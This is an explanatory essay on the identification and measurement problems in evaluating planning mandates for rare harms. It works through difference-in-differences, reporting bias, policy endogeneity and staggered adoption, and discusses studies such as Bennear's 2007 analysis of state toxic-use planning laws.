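# Identification and measurement problems in evaluating planning mandates for rare harms

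## What is a planning mandate, and what would show that one works?

A planning mandate is a law that requires firms to write a plan for controlling a risk, and usually to act on it, but lets them decide what the plan contains. Scholars of regulation call this management-based regulation. Governments have used it for food processing, chemical plants, pipelines, offshore drilling and railways. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that it also suits artificial intelligence. Some governments now require safety plans from the developers of the most capable AI models.

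Many planning mandates exist to prevent disasters, but disasters are rare even where no mandate applies, so a few years without one after a mandate takes effect prove very little. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a committee report on regulating industries such as pipelines and offshore oil, calls the effectiveness of rules against rare catastrophes "inherently difficult to assess".

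### Rules about plans, actions and results

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. A firm plans, acts, and produces outputs, which include harm to other people as well as goods for sale. A technology-based rule applies to the acting stage, such as a requirement to install a certain type of valve. A performance-based rule applies to the output stage, such as a limit on sulphur dioxide emissions. A planning mandate applies to the planning stage. The firm has to study its own hazards and decide what to do about them, and the government checks that it has done so.

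Massachusetts has had such a law for toxic chemicals, the Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA), since 1989. Firms that use large quantities of these chemicals must trace how the chemicals move through their plants, write a plan for using less, and have a state-authorised planner certify it. TURA does not require them to carry out the plan.

In workplace safety, the standard example is the process safety management rule that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted in 1992. It requires firms to carry out their plans as well as write them. Any plant that holds more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals must work out what could go wrong in each of its processes, write operating procedures, certify them every year and audit its compliance every three years.

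The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added a rule on chemical accidents in 1996. It closely resembles OSHA's rule, but it protects people outside the plant as well as workers, and it requires an emergency response plan. EPA and state inspectors can arrive unannounced to check whether a firm has followed its own plan.

Coglianese and Lazer think the case for a planning mandate is strongest where plants differ too much for one technology to suit them all and the government cannot measure the harm cheaply. The second condition also makes the law harder to evaluate. A regulator that could count the harm reliably might well have set a limit on it instead, so planning mandates tend to be used where outcome data are already poor.

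People often call these laws "performance-based" because they leave firms so much freedom. The National Academies committee rejects the label because the laws require a firm to run a management system, which is a means, and do not require it to show any particular result. A firm can therefore comply fully and still have an explosion, while another ignores the rule for twenty years without having one. A high compliance rate does not by itself show that the rule prevents explosions.

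### From the law to the disaster that does not happen

A planning mandate prevents disasters only if four steps happen in turn. The law must lead firms to write plans, and the plans must change what people do at the plant. The new practices must then reduce precursor events, which are small leaks, failed valves and other minor problems that can precede serious ones. Finally, fewer precursor events must lead to fewer disasters. Much of the available evidence concerns the early steps because they are by far the easiest to observe, but that evidence does not show that the later steps happen.

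Even the first link can fail. American meat and poultry plants must analyse their contamination hazards and plan controls for them. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 of these plants in depth in 2000–01 and found an incomplete hazard analysis in 42, according to figures that Coglianese and Lazer cite.

Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to show how a plan's effect on practice depends on what the firm stands to gain. Planning costs the firm an amount *C*. Carrying out the plan brings it a net payoff *M*, which it discovers only by planning. If the firm expects *M* to be smaller than *C*, it will not plan unless the law requires it to. If the required planning shows that *M* is positive, perhaps because using less solvent also means buying less, the firm will carry out the plan for its own sake, and a law like TURA is enough. If *M* is negative, the firm will carry out the plan only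 if the expected penalty for ignoring it is larger than the loss.

Requiring firms to carry out their plans can discourage them from looking for hazards or reporting them. For example, a firm deciding whether to study its plant might see a 10% chance of finding a saving worth $1 million and a 10% chance of finding a hazard that the regulator will force it to fix for $2 million. The study has an expected loss of $100,000, so the firm would rather not look. If the law makes it look anyway, it has a reason to leave the expensive hazard out of the plan. A short, reassuring plan may therefore mean that the plant is safe or that its managers avoided the hard questions.

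Some evidence suggests that plans change practice. In one survey of Massachusetts facilities, about 80% reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified under TURA. These results are self-reported, and they don't show how much toxic releases fell or whether anyone's health improved.

The last link is the least secure. The National Academies committee warns that data on precursors may not track the risk of major incidents closely enough to support enforceable targets, though it still thinks regulators should collect them. For example, a plant might halve the number of leaking seals without reducing the risk of a runaway reaction that could poison a town.

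A fall in accidents after a company adopts a plan is not enough to show that the plan caused it. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies* (2006) describes the case of Louisiana Pacific, a wood-products company that adopted an environmental management system after the EPA sued it over unlawful air releases. One of its plants then found a way to recycle wood chips, which cut waste and saved money. The system may have led to this improvement, but the lawsuit could have frightened managers into both adopting the system and making the improvement. In that case, requiring the same system at a company with indifferent managers might achieve nothing.

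### Compared with what?

Massachusetts reported that toxic emissions fell 87% over TURA's first decade and attributed at least part of the decline to the law. Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states without comparable programmes also saw better-than-average declines. The 87% figure is the change from Massachusetts's own earlier emissions. To judge the law's effect, an evaluator would want to compare what Massachusetts firms emitted with what they would have emitted in the same years without the law. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so every study of a planning mandate has to estimate it.

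The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among firms that the law does not cover from the change among firms that it does. In the simplest case it needs only four averages. Here is an invented example, in accidental releases per 100 plants per year:

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated plants | 40 | 24 | −16 |
| Unregulated plants | 30 | 24 | −6 |

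Releases fell by 16 at the regulated plants, from 40 to 24, and by 6 at the comparison plants, from 30 to 24. Difference-in-differences therefore estimates that the law prevented 10 releases (−16 − (−6) = −10). This assumes that without the law, releases at the regulated plants would also have fallen by 6, to 34. Looking only at the regulated plants would credit the law with preventing all 16, while comparing the two groups only after the law would suggest that it did nothing, because both had 24 releases.

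All of this rests on the assumption of parallel trends: without the law, the average for both groups would have changed by the same amount. In symbols, let *Y*⁰ be the number of releases a plant would have without the law, let *D* = 1 for regulated plants and *D* = 0 for unregulated ones, and let *E* stand for an average. Then parallel trends means

$$E[Y^0_{\text{after}} - Y^0_{\text{before}} \mid D=1] = E[Y^0_{\text{after}} - Y^0_{\text{before}} \mid D=0]$$

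The term that nobody can observe is the first one, the releases that regulated plants would have had afterwards with no law. Rearranging the equation supplies it:

$$E[Y^0_{\text{after}} \mid D=1] = 40 + (24 - 30) = 34$$

This step also assumes that the law did not affect the "before" figure for regulated plants, which is false if they changed their behaviour before it took effect. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the method, lists this as a separate assumption, "no anticipatory effects". The law must also have no effect on the unregulated plants.

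The two groups may start from different levels, as they do here with 40 and 30, because only the change matters. But whether two changes count as the same depends on the scale, as *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out for wages and the logarithm of wages. Releases at the unregulated plants fell by 6, or 20%. If we assume that the regulated plants would have had the same percentage fall without the law, their counterfactual is 32 instead of 34, and the law prevented 8 releases instead of 10. Both assumptions are reasonable, but in general they cannot both be true when the groups start from different levels, so the analyst has to choose one and defend it.

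### How an estimate goes wrong

A study that reports the 10 prevented releases could be wrong because of the comparison it makes, the numbers it uses, or chance. Reducing one of these sources of error often does nothing to reduce the others.

A wrong comparison is a failure of identification, the term for the reasons to believe that the law, and not something else, caused the estimated difference. Suppose the regulated plants were older and already due to replace their tanks, so that their releases would have fallen by 12 without the law. Their counterfactual is then 28, and the law prevented 4 releases. More data would not reveal the mistake. Even a study of ten thousand plants with perfect records would still give an estimate of 10, and a very precise one. Any comparison between places that chose to pass a law and places that did not has to address this problem, including Lori Bennear's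 study of pollution planning laws in 14 American states.

Failures of measurement are about the four numbers themselves. Nobody has a list of every release, only of the ones that somebody noticed and wrote down. By definition,

recorded events = true events × reporting rate

where the reporting rate is the share of true events that reach the record. Dividing the "after" figure by the "before" figure gives

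$$\frac{\text{recorded after}}{\text{recorded before}} = \frac{\text{true after}}{\text{true before}} \times \frac{\text{rate after}}{\text{rate before}}$$

If the reporting rate is the same in both years, the last fraction equals 1 and drops out, so incomplete reporting does not distort the percentage change. For example, if the regulated plants report half their releases in each year, the true fall from 40 to 24 appears in the record as a fall from 20 to 12, which is also 40%.

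Now suppose the law also makes plants better at noticing and reporting releases, and the reporting rate rises from 50% to 90%. Recorded releases rise from 20 to 21.6, an 8% increase, even though actual releases have fallen by 40%. If the law instead makes plants afraid to report and the rate drops to 25%, recorded releases fall from 20 to 6, and a 40% reduction looks like 70%. We should expect some change in the reporting rate under a planning mandate, because a firm that starts tracking its incidents systematically, as firms do under OSHA's rule, will probably find more of them.

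An unregulated comparison group removes part of this problem. If a new national form changes reporting by the same proportion everywhere, dividing the ratio for regulated plants by the ratio for unregulated ones cancels the distortion. The distortion remains if the law changes reporting only at the plants it covers.

A constant reporting rate cancels out of a ratio but not out of a difference. With a constant rate of 50%, the true fall of 16 appears as a fall of 8. Now suppose that the law has no effect and releases fall by 10 in both groups, but regulated plants report half of their releases and unregulated plants report all of them. The recorded falls are 5 and 10, so difference-in-differences wrongly attributes 5 extra releases to the law, even though neither group's reporting rate has changed.

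The remaining problem is precision. Even with a good comparison and perfect records, there may be too few events to distinguish a law's effect from luck. The invented plants had dozens of releases a year. Suppose instead that an industry averages one disaster per decade and a law halves that risk, which would be a great success. If disasters strike independently of one another, the chance of a decade with none is about 37% without the law and 61% with it. A decade without a disaster is therefore only weak evidence that the law works, because it would be fairly likely even if the law had no effect.

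Observing more plants for more years makes estimates more precise, but for disasters, collecting enough data can take a very long time. Smaller events, such as leaks, are much more common, so counting them gives a more precise estimate, but of the mandate's effect on leaks rather than on disasters. Of the steps connecting a mandate to fewer disasters, the step from fewer leaks to fewer disasters has the least evidence.

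## Do the places that adopt planning laws differ from those that do not?

Places that adopt planning laws usually differ from those that do not, and some of the differences directly affect pollution and accidents. In the 1990s, 14 American states had new laws that made manufacturers plan how to cut their toxic chemicals. A legislature may pass such a law because voters want it, because something has gone badly wrong, or because local industry doesn't oppose it, and each of these can change what factories release even if the law has no effect. When the reasons for adopting a law also affect the outcome under study, economists call the problem policy endogeneity.

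In *Unnatural Experiments?*, Besley and Case (2000) warned researchers against treating the American states as ready-made experiments. They argued that states may choose policies in response to their economic and political conditions. Their example was workers' compensation, the benefits that employees receive after an injury at work. A legislature might raise these benefits during a boom, for example, when employers can afford them. If employment then rose, a simple comparison with other states would attribute the effects of the boom to the benefits. To avoid this error, the researcher has to find out why the legislature acted and account for those reasons.

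### Why some states adopt and others do not

People in richer or greener states are more likely to demand a planning law, and they can also put pressure on firms without one. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, studied releases of 17 toxic chemicals that, by their account, the government did not regulate at the time. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states with a higher estimated share of people in conservation groups, their measure of the threat of regulation. If firms cut pollution to head off a law, some of the reduction will happen whether or not the law passes. A steady difference in the level of releases would not bias a difference-in-differences estimate, but growing pressure from voters would.

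Greener states can also cut releases more slowly, because they have fewer cuts left to make. Gray and Shadbegian, in EPA's *Environmental Behavior and Decision-Making*, followed 150 pulp and paper mills from 1996 to 2005, as a federal rule on their toxic releases took effect. They measured each state's strictness by how its members of Congress voted on the environment. Mills in stricter states had lower releases before the rule and made smaller cuts afterwards, which suggests that they had already made some of the required reductions. Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, found a similar gap in starting levels for state pollution prevention programmes, a wider class than planning laws that includes technical advice and grants. Average releases per facility in states that adopted a programme before 1990 were 60% of those in states that adopted one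 later.

Disasters create a different problem, because a legislature that acts after an unusually bad year is likely to see an improvement even if its law does nothing. If 50 states each average 10 serious chemical releases a year, and only chance makes one year differ from another, two or three of them will have 16 or more in a typical year. Those states will average about 17 releases that year and 10 the next, whether or not they pass a law. If they all pass one, this regression to the mean will look like a reduction of about 40% caused by the law. Subtracting the change in the other states doesn't correct the error, because they stay close to 10 throughout.

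A longer baseline helps. If the researcher averages the five years up to the law, the bad year gets only a fifth of the weight, and the spurious fall shrinks to about 12%. But when disasters are rare, even a long baseline may contain only the event that prompted the law. A state that has an explosion every 20 years on average has about a 95% chance of getting through the next year without one, even if the law has no effect. The explosion may also frighten managers and insurers into taking more care before any legislature acts, and a longer baseline doesn't correct for that.

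Industry also influences whether a planning law passes. Firms have little reason to fight one if they are already replacing their old equipment or use few of the chemicals it covers. If a law passes for this reason, evaluators will credit it with improvements that were already under way. In the model in Maxwell and colleagues' paper, however, firms can cut pollution voluntarily by enough that consumers no longer find it worthwhile to lobby for a law. The states where industry improves fastest may then never adopt one, and their progress in the comparison group will make other states' laws look ineffective.

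### What this does to the estimate

The size of the error follows from the definition of difference-in-differences. Keep *Y*⁰ and *D* from the equation for parallel trends, and write *Y* for the releases that the researcher observes and Δ for the change from before the law to after it. Let τ be the law's true average effect on regulated plants. Their observed change is what would have happened anyway plus the effect of the law:

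$$E[\Delta Y \mid D=1] = E[\Delta Y^0 \mid D=1] + \tau$$

For unregulated plants the observed change is simply *E*[Δ*Y*⁰ | *D* = 0], as long as the law does not affect them. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{estimate} = \tau + \big(E[\Delta Y^0 \mid D=1] - E[\Delta Y^0 \mid D=0]\big)$$

The term in brackets is the bias, which is zero only under parallel trends. Parallel trends does not require *D* to be random, but whatever led states to adopt the law must be unrelated to how their releases would have changed without it.

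In the invented figures below, average releases are in thousands of pounds per plant, and the middle column of figures gives the counterfactual.

| | Before | After, without the law | After, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Useless law:** adopting states | 100 | 72 | 72 |
| Other states | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| **Useful law:** adopting states | 100 | 112.5 | 90 |
| Other states | 100 | 90 | 90 |

In the first case, voters in the adopting states turned against pollution and firms responded, so releases would have fallen to 72 without the law. The researcher assumes they would have fallen to 90, as they did elsewhere. Since 72 is 20% less than 90, a law that did nothing appears to have cut releases by 20%. In the formula, τ is 0 and the bias is −28 − (−10) = −18.

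The second law cuts releases by 20%, from the 112.5 that would have occurred without it to 90. But the adopting states passed it because their chemical production was growing, and their releases fall by exactly as much as those in other states. Here τ is −22.5, the bias is +22.5 and the estimate is zero.

American states that adopted prescription drug monitoring programmes, which are meant to curb opioid misuse, may have differed beforehand from states that did not. *Geographic Spillover Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs (PDMPs)* (2021) argues that the states most likely to adopt them were those with more opioid misuse, or faster growth in sales or overdoses. If so, a simple comparison of states with and without the programmes would make the laws look less effective than they were.

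An estimate can serve as an upper or lower limit on a law's effect if the direction of its bias is known. *Policy Evaluation during a Pandemic* (2021) derives the same kind of bias for Covid-19 policies and concludes that its sign is generally unknowable in advance. In that setting, the sign can change with the date of the first cases or of the policy. For planning laws, pressure from voters tends to make the law look more effective than it is, while a shortage of easy cuts in greener states tends to make it look less effective, and both can occur in the same state.

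### Fourteen states and 31,000 plants

Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of planning mandates on pollution. She used the adoption of such laws by 14 states in the 1990s and followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the United States. She took her outcomes from the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), the public register in which industrial facilities report their own releases of listed chemicals. The outcomes were the total pounds of toxic chemicals a plant released, the number of chemicals it reported, and whether it took steps to prevent pollution at its source, such as changing a process to create less waste.

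*Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's final report on the grant behind this research, describes an analysis that controlled for state residents' environmental preferences, other regulation, the characteristics of plants and their parent firms, and changes over time unrelated to the planning laws. The analysis found that plants subject to the laws had a 30% larger reduction in releases than other plants and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution.

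The 30% figure could mean two things. Suppose releases at unregulated plants fell by 40%. If the fall at regulated plants was 30% larger, their releases fell by 52%, to 48 pounds for every 100 they released before. If regulated plants instead ended up 30% below the 60 pounds they would otherwise have released, they released 42 pounds. Neither reading means that the laws cut the country's toxic releases by 30%.

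Comparing changes in releases removes the effect of any steady difference between states, such as Massachusetts having newer plants or more environmentally minded voters than Ohio. It also removes the effect of any national change that shifts releases by the same amount everywhere. The controls adjust for differences the researcher can measure, such as one state having more large plants than another.

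Any unmeasured factor that changed differently in the 14 states could still bias the comparison. Voters may have become more hostile to pollution in the years when the laws passed, or governors who signed planning laws may also have told inspectors to be tougher. Controlling for environmental preferences removes only part of the bias if the measure is rough. The measures in the two studies above, conservation-group membership and votes in Congress, are both rough guides to how much pressure a plant manager feels.

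Bui defends this kind of study in her own work on the wider class of programmes, arguing that a single plant is generally too small to influence state policy, so its releases are unlikely to determine when the state adopts a programme. This addresses the possibility that a plant's pollution caused the law, but not the possibility of a common cause, such as a change in public opinion that leads the legislature to act and hundreds of plants to cut their releases at the same time. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011), which estimates that these programmes reduced annual releases by 11–15%, also treats the adoption dates as unrelated to other influences on pollution.

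The laws in Bennear's study also required more than plans. According to Stavins and Miller, plants had to file public progress reports, and four states made them disclose every year how much of each chemical they used. Some of the 30% may therefore be due to publicity.

### A later study finds more activity but little less pollution

Ramirez Harrington (2013), in *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, found less encouraging results for similar laws. Her sample was facilities that reported to the TRI from 1991 to 2001 and belonged to large American companies in the S&P 500. She agreed with Bennear that mandatory planning led plants to do more to prevent pollution, especially plants that had done it before. But she concluded that neither planning nor reporting requirements meaningfully reduced toxic releases. Numerical reduction goals lowered releases, but only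 at facilities that had faced a lot of enforcement action.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counted as the law. Bennear estimated the combined effect of planning and public reporting requirements, in states that were also likely to have other policies on toxic waste. Ramirez Harrington separated the policy instruments, and she did find that toxic waste legislation as a whole reduced releases. If states tend to adopt planning laws while they are tightening toxic waste policy generally, Bennear's estimate could include some of the effect of that wider effort. This would be ordinary policy endogeneity, and her controls for other regulation may not have removed all of it.

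The samples differ too. A planning mandate helps most when a firm would not otherwise have studied its own processes. Large listed companies have engineers and environmental departments, and many had probably already found the easy savings. Smaller plants, which make up much of American manufacturing, may have had more to learn. Ramirez Harrington's data also begin two years after Massachusetts passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act, so they include no pre-law baseline for that state's plants.

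Her statistical method was also different. A dynamic panel model includes last year's releases among the causes of this year's:

$$Y_t = \rho Y_{t-1} + \beta D_t + \text{other factors}$$

Controlling for past outcomes is a sensible precaution when states adopt laws in response to past pollution. *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (2024) notes that air pollution policies often target places because of their past pollution levels, and that a model that omits past outcomes will then be biased no matter how many places or years it covers. Including past outcomes introduces Nickell bias, but this bias is smaller and researchers can correct for it.

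The coefficient β in such a model is the law's effect in its first year. Lower releases in one year also lower releases in the next, so a permanent law eventually changes annual releases by β/(1 − ρ). If ρ = 0.8 and a law cuts releases by 5 units in its first year, releases are 9 units lower in the second year, and the reduction eventually approaches 25 units. A first-year estimate can therefore look negligible next to an estimate of the total change over several years, even when the two are consistent.

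I don't think arithmetic explains the whole disagreement, though, because other evidence supports the weaker result. Khanna, Deltas, Joshi and Harrington, in the same EPA collection as Gray and Shadbegian, also studied S&P 500 firms and found that steps to prevent pollution had a weak and short-lived effect on releases. Steps taken a year earlier lowered a plant's releases, but older ones had no significant effect or even slightly increased them. Together, the two studies of state laws are fairly good evidence that planning mandates change what firms do, but it is uncertain how much less firms release as a result.

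### How far the remedies go

The usual first step is to give every plant its own baseline, called a fixed effect, so that the analysis compares each plant with itself in other years. This controls for anything about a plant that doesn't change over time. With only two periods, it gives the same estimate as difference-in-differences, so it corrects neither error in the table.

A researcher can go further by giving each state its own straight-line trend. If the change in releases had already differed by the same 18 between adopting and other states in every earlier period, the trends would account for the gap, and the estimate would correctly show no effect from the useless law. This fails if public opinion shifted in the same year as the law, because the earlier trend would not reflect that shift. State trends can also hide a real effect. Firms take years to carry out their plans, so a successful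 mandate may lower releases gradually, and a line fitted through the whole period will absorb some of that decline.

Researchers often check whether outcomes in the two groups were moving in parallel before the law. An event study does this by tracking the gap between the groups year by year. Huet-Vaughn and Benzarti (2020), in *Modern US Workers' Compensation and Work-Related Injury*, used one to study nine kinds of state reform to the benefits that Besley and Case had examined. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) explains that the check can miss a real divergence, and that relying only on results that pass it introduces selection bias. It proposes dropping the groups of adopters for which parallel trends are not credible and reporting the effect for the rest. An evaluator of planning laws could do the same, but would not learn the law's effect in the states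 left out.

Matching pairs each regulated plant with a similar unregulated one. *Evaluating Environmental Policies* (Bennear and Coglianese 2004) gives the example of a Massachusetts law on electronics plants, where the researcher matches each plant under the law with a Connecticut plant of the same size. Exact matches quickly become scarce as researchers match on more characteristics, so they often match on the propensity score, the probability that a plant with those characteristics would come under the law.

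Michael Greenstone used matching and regression to study American counties that faced stricter rules because they had failed to meet federal standards for sulphur dioxide. Sulphur dioxide had fallen faster in these counties than elsewhere. After allowing for income, employment, population and other factors, Greenstone found that the stricter rules explained only a small part of the fall, and that this part was generally not statistically significant. However, matching can account only for what researchers can measure, and Bennear and Coglianese point out that datasets rarely record a manager's personal commitment to the environment.

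Matching states on past releases can fail to correct for regression to the mean. Suppose two states each had 16 serious releases last year, one because that is its usual number and the other because of bad luck. Next year we should expect 16 in the first and fewer in the second. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (2026) shows that when adoption depends on both the permanent level and last year's result, ordinary difference-in-differences and the version that conditions on last year's result are both biased, even in a simple simulation where the policy has the same effect on everyone.

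Another approach is to compare plants just either side of a state line, which share a labour market, suppliers and often customers. This helps when the hidden influences are regional, but not when they stop at the border. *To What Extent do Labor Market Outcomes respond to UI Extensions?* (2021) examines this risk for unemployment benefits. State economic conditions trigger extensions of these benefits, so neighbouring counties in different states can differ in both their benefits and the conditions that led to them. The paper tests for this kind of bias and cannot rule it out. Each state also has its own environmental inspectors, budget and attorney general, so a border comparison of planning laws would run the same risk.

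Researchers use instruments to try to isolate the part of adoption that is accidental. An instrument is something that affects whether a plant comes under a policy but has no other connection with the outcome. Bennear and Coglianese imagine an agency that invites a random sample of plants to join a voluntary programme. Suppose 60% of invited plants join, compared with 20% of the others, and releases average 4 units lower among the invited plants. The invitation can reduce releases only by getting more plants to join, and it raised membership by 40 percentage points, so joining reduced releases by an average of 10 units (4/0.4) at the plants that joined because they were invited. The effect on other plants may be different.

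Governments don't assign planning mandates at random, so researchers look to politics for instruments. *Unnatural Experiments?* compares difference-in-differences estimates with estimates that use political variables as instruments for workers' compensation benefits. *Can Policy Changes Be Treated as Natural Experiments?* uses the timing of state legislative elections as an instrument for cigarette and beer taxes, and its estimates of how those taxes affect demand differ sizably from conventional ones.

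Politics can affect pollution in ways other than through planning laws. A party that wins an election and passes a planning law may also hire inspectors and sue polluters. Suppose its victory raises the chance of a planning law by 40 percentage points and lowers average releases by 4 units, entirely through the extra inspections. The same division, 4/0.4, then gives an estimated effect of 10 units for a law that had no effect. Maxwell and colleagues found that conservation-group membership was associated with lower releases of chemicals that they considered unregulated. Membership would therefore be a poor instrument for a planning law, however well it predicted which states adopted one. The timing of elections is a better candidate because the calendar is fixed in advance, but enforcement may follow the same calendar.

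None of these methods proves that selection is absent, so it makes sense to ask how much of it would be needed to erase the result. *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (2025) traces this approach to Manski and Pepper, and to Rambachan and Roth, who limit how far the departure from parallel trends after a policy can differ from the departures before it. Take the estimate of −18 for the useless law, and imagine that in earlier periods of the same length the gap between the two groups never changed by more than 6. If the departure after the law could be up to *k* times as large, then, ignoring sampling error,

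$$-18 - 6k \;\le\; \tau \;\le\; -18 + 6k$$

With *k* = 1, the law prevented between 12 and 24 units. The range first includes zero at *k* = 3, so selection would have to be three times as strong as anything in the earlier data to explain the whole result. Selection was exactly that strong in this example. A researcher couldn't learn this from the bounds, but critics and defenders of the law could use them to debate a specific number. *Channel Adoption Pathways and Post-Adoption Behavior* (2025) applies a test of this kind to retail customers, in comparisons where parallel trends looked doubtful. Its results remained statistically significant even when the test allowed for departures from parallel trends larger than those in the earlier data.

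Selection could explain all of Bennear's 30% only if releases in the 14 states would have fallen more than elsewhere even without planning laws. If releases at unregulated plants fell by 40%, those in the 14 states would have had to fall by 52%, or by 58% on the other reading of her figure. That gap of 12 to 18 percentage points would have to remain after her controls. A gap of that size is not implausible, given that releases of the 17 chemicals studied by Maxwell and colleagues fell by 40% in just five years. Selection could plausibly account for a good part of the 30%, but it could account for all of it only if the controls for voters and other regulation missed a great deal.

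## What if states adopt at different times and firms act early or late?

When firms act before a law's official start date, or take years to carry out their plans, a before-and-after comparison usually understates the law's effect. If states also adopt the law in different years, the standard regression can make a successful law look harmful. Both problems can arise even when all states would have followed parallel trends without the law.

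### When does a planning law begin?

A researcher could date a planning law from the year a legislator introduces the bill, the year the legislature enacts it, the year it takes effect, the year plans are due, or the year firms carry them out. Some managers will replace a leaking solvent tank as soon as the bill passes, to avoid describing it in a plan. Economists call this anticipation. Other managers will do nothing until the plan is due, or until an inspector asks to see it.

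The invented figures below show average releases in the regulated states, in thousands of pounds per plant. Releases in the other states stay at 100 throughout, so the whole fall is due to the law. The last column shows the difference-in-differences estimate if the researcher starts the "after" period in that year.

| Year | Stage | Releases | Estimate with this start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No bill | 100 | |
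| 2 | Bill introduced | 100 | −17.1 |
| 3 | Bill enacted | 95 | −20.0 |
| 4 | Law in force | 90 | −21.3 |
| 5 | Plans due | 85 | −22.5 |
| 6 | Plans carried out | 70 | −24.0 |
| 7 | | 70 | |
| 8 | | 70 | |

The law eventually cuts releases by 30, but none of the five start dates produces that estimate. With an early start date, the "after" period includes years when firms had done little, which shrinks the estimated effect. With a late one, the "before" period includes years of partial compliance, so the baseline is too low. To estimate the eventual effect, the researcher has to leave out years 3 to 5 and compare years 1 and 2 with years 6 to 8.

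The estimate of −20 from the enactment date correctly measures something different, the law's average effect over the six years since enactment, because firms had not responded before then. *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, a guide for practitioners by Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), recommends treating the announcement as the start of a policy if people react to it.

The same arithmetic works when some plants act and others don't. Suppose that carrying out a plan changes a plant's releases by τ, and that no plant in the comparison states does so. Then

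$$\text{estimate} = \tau \times (\text{share of plants acting after} - \text{share acting before})$$

If τ is −30, and 20% of plants had acted before the official start and an average of 60% had acted afterwards, the estimate is −30 × (0.6 − 0.2) = −12. A reader could easily conclude from this that the law was weak, even though the plans worked well at the plants that carried them out.

Anticipation can also exaggerate the effect. If each plant will be judged against its releases in the year before the law takes effect, managers have a reason to postpone easy cuts until that year is over. Suppose this raises baseline releases from 100 to 105, and releases later fall to 70. The estimate is −35, although the law's real effect is −30.

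Indonesian schools could switch to a computer-based national exam designed to stop cheating, and some began to limit cheating before they switched. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (Augustin, Gutknecht and Liu, 2025) estimates that about 15% of schools were acting early in 2018 and up to 30% in 2019. Allowing for this made the exam's estimated effect on test scores slightly larger.

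Augustin and colleagues show that a wrong start date biases the standard regression even if the policy has the same effect in every place and year. The date can be wrong because the records are poor. As an example, Augustin and colleagues cite a study of juries that dated a reform of capital punishment from the first year with no recorded death sentences, although the law may have changed earlier. Their correction instead uses comparisons with groups and years that early action had not yet affected. For a planning law, that could mean taking a baseline from three years before enactment, if the data go back that far.

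### When states adopt in different years

Staggered adoption, in which jurisdictions adopt the same kind of law in different years, seems to be an advantage because a recession might coincide with one state's law but is unlikely to coincide with ten laws passed in ten different years. More than half of the difference-in-differences studies in leading finance and accounting journals from 2000 to 2019 used this design, according to a count that Augustin and colleagues cite.

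For many years researchers analysed such data with a two-way fixed effects regression. It gives each state *s* its own baseline and each year *t* its own national change, and estimates a single number, β, for the law:

$$Y_{st} = \alpha_s + \lambda_t + \beta D_{st} + \text{error}$$

*D* is 1 once a state has adopted the law and 0 before. The regression estimates β by comparing states where *D* changes with states where it doesn't. A state that adopted five years ago has *D* = 1 both this year and last year, so the regression uses it as a comparison state, even though its releases may still be falling because of its own law.

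In a hypothetical example, releases in each of three states would have stayed at 100 without a law. The law cuts releases by 10 in its first year and by 40 in its second, as firms carry out their plans.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early state (adopts in year 2) | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Late state (adopts in year 3) | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Third state (never adopts) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

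The law was in force for two years in the early state and one in the late state. Its average effect over those three state-years was −20, but the regression estimate is −10.

Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, explains where such an answer comes from. He proves that the regression estimate is a weighted average of all the simple comparisons between two groups and two periods. In this example there are four:

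| Comparison | Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Early state with third state | −25 | 1/3 |
| Late state with third state | −10 | 1/3 |
| Early state with late state, years 1 and 2 | −10 | 1/6 |
| Late state with early state, years 2 and 3 | +20 | 1/6 |

The +20 is wrong because it compares the late state with the early one while the early state's law was taking full effect. Econometricians call this a "forbidden" comparison. Between years 2 and 3, releases fell by 10 in the late state and by 30 in the early one. Subtracting gives −10 − (−30) = +20, as if adopting the law had increased pollution.

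Now suppose there were no third state. Only the two comparisons between the early and late states remain, with equal weights, and the regression gives (−10 + 20)/2 = +5. This estimate implies that the law increased pollution, even though it reduced pollution in every state that adopted it.

This problem doesn't arise if the law's effect is constant. If the early state had stayed at 90 in year 3, all four comparisons would have given −10. Goodman-Bacon concludes that the regression can be read causally only if effects don't change over time and trends are parallel. The effects of planning mandates are unlikely to be constant, because firms have to study their plants before they can change them.

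An estimator that Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published in 2021 avoids the forbidden comparisons. It estimates a separate effect for each group of adopters in each year, measured from the last year before that group adopted. For states that adopted in year *g*, the effect in year *t* is

$$E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{adopted in } g] - E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{not adopted by } t]$$

For the early state in year 3, this is (60 − 100) − (100 − 100) = −40, with the third state as the comparison. It is −10 for both the early state in year 2 and the late state in year 3. The researcher can average all three to get −20, or report −10 for a law's first year and −40 for its second. CRAN's *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time*, a guide to the software for this method, uses the label "bad!!!" for comparisons with already treated units.

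Without the third state, every state has the law by year 3, leaving no state without it for comparison. The method can then estimate only the early state's effect of −10 in year 2, not the much larger effect in year 3.

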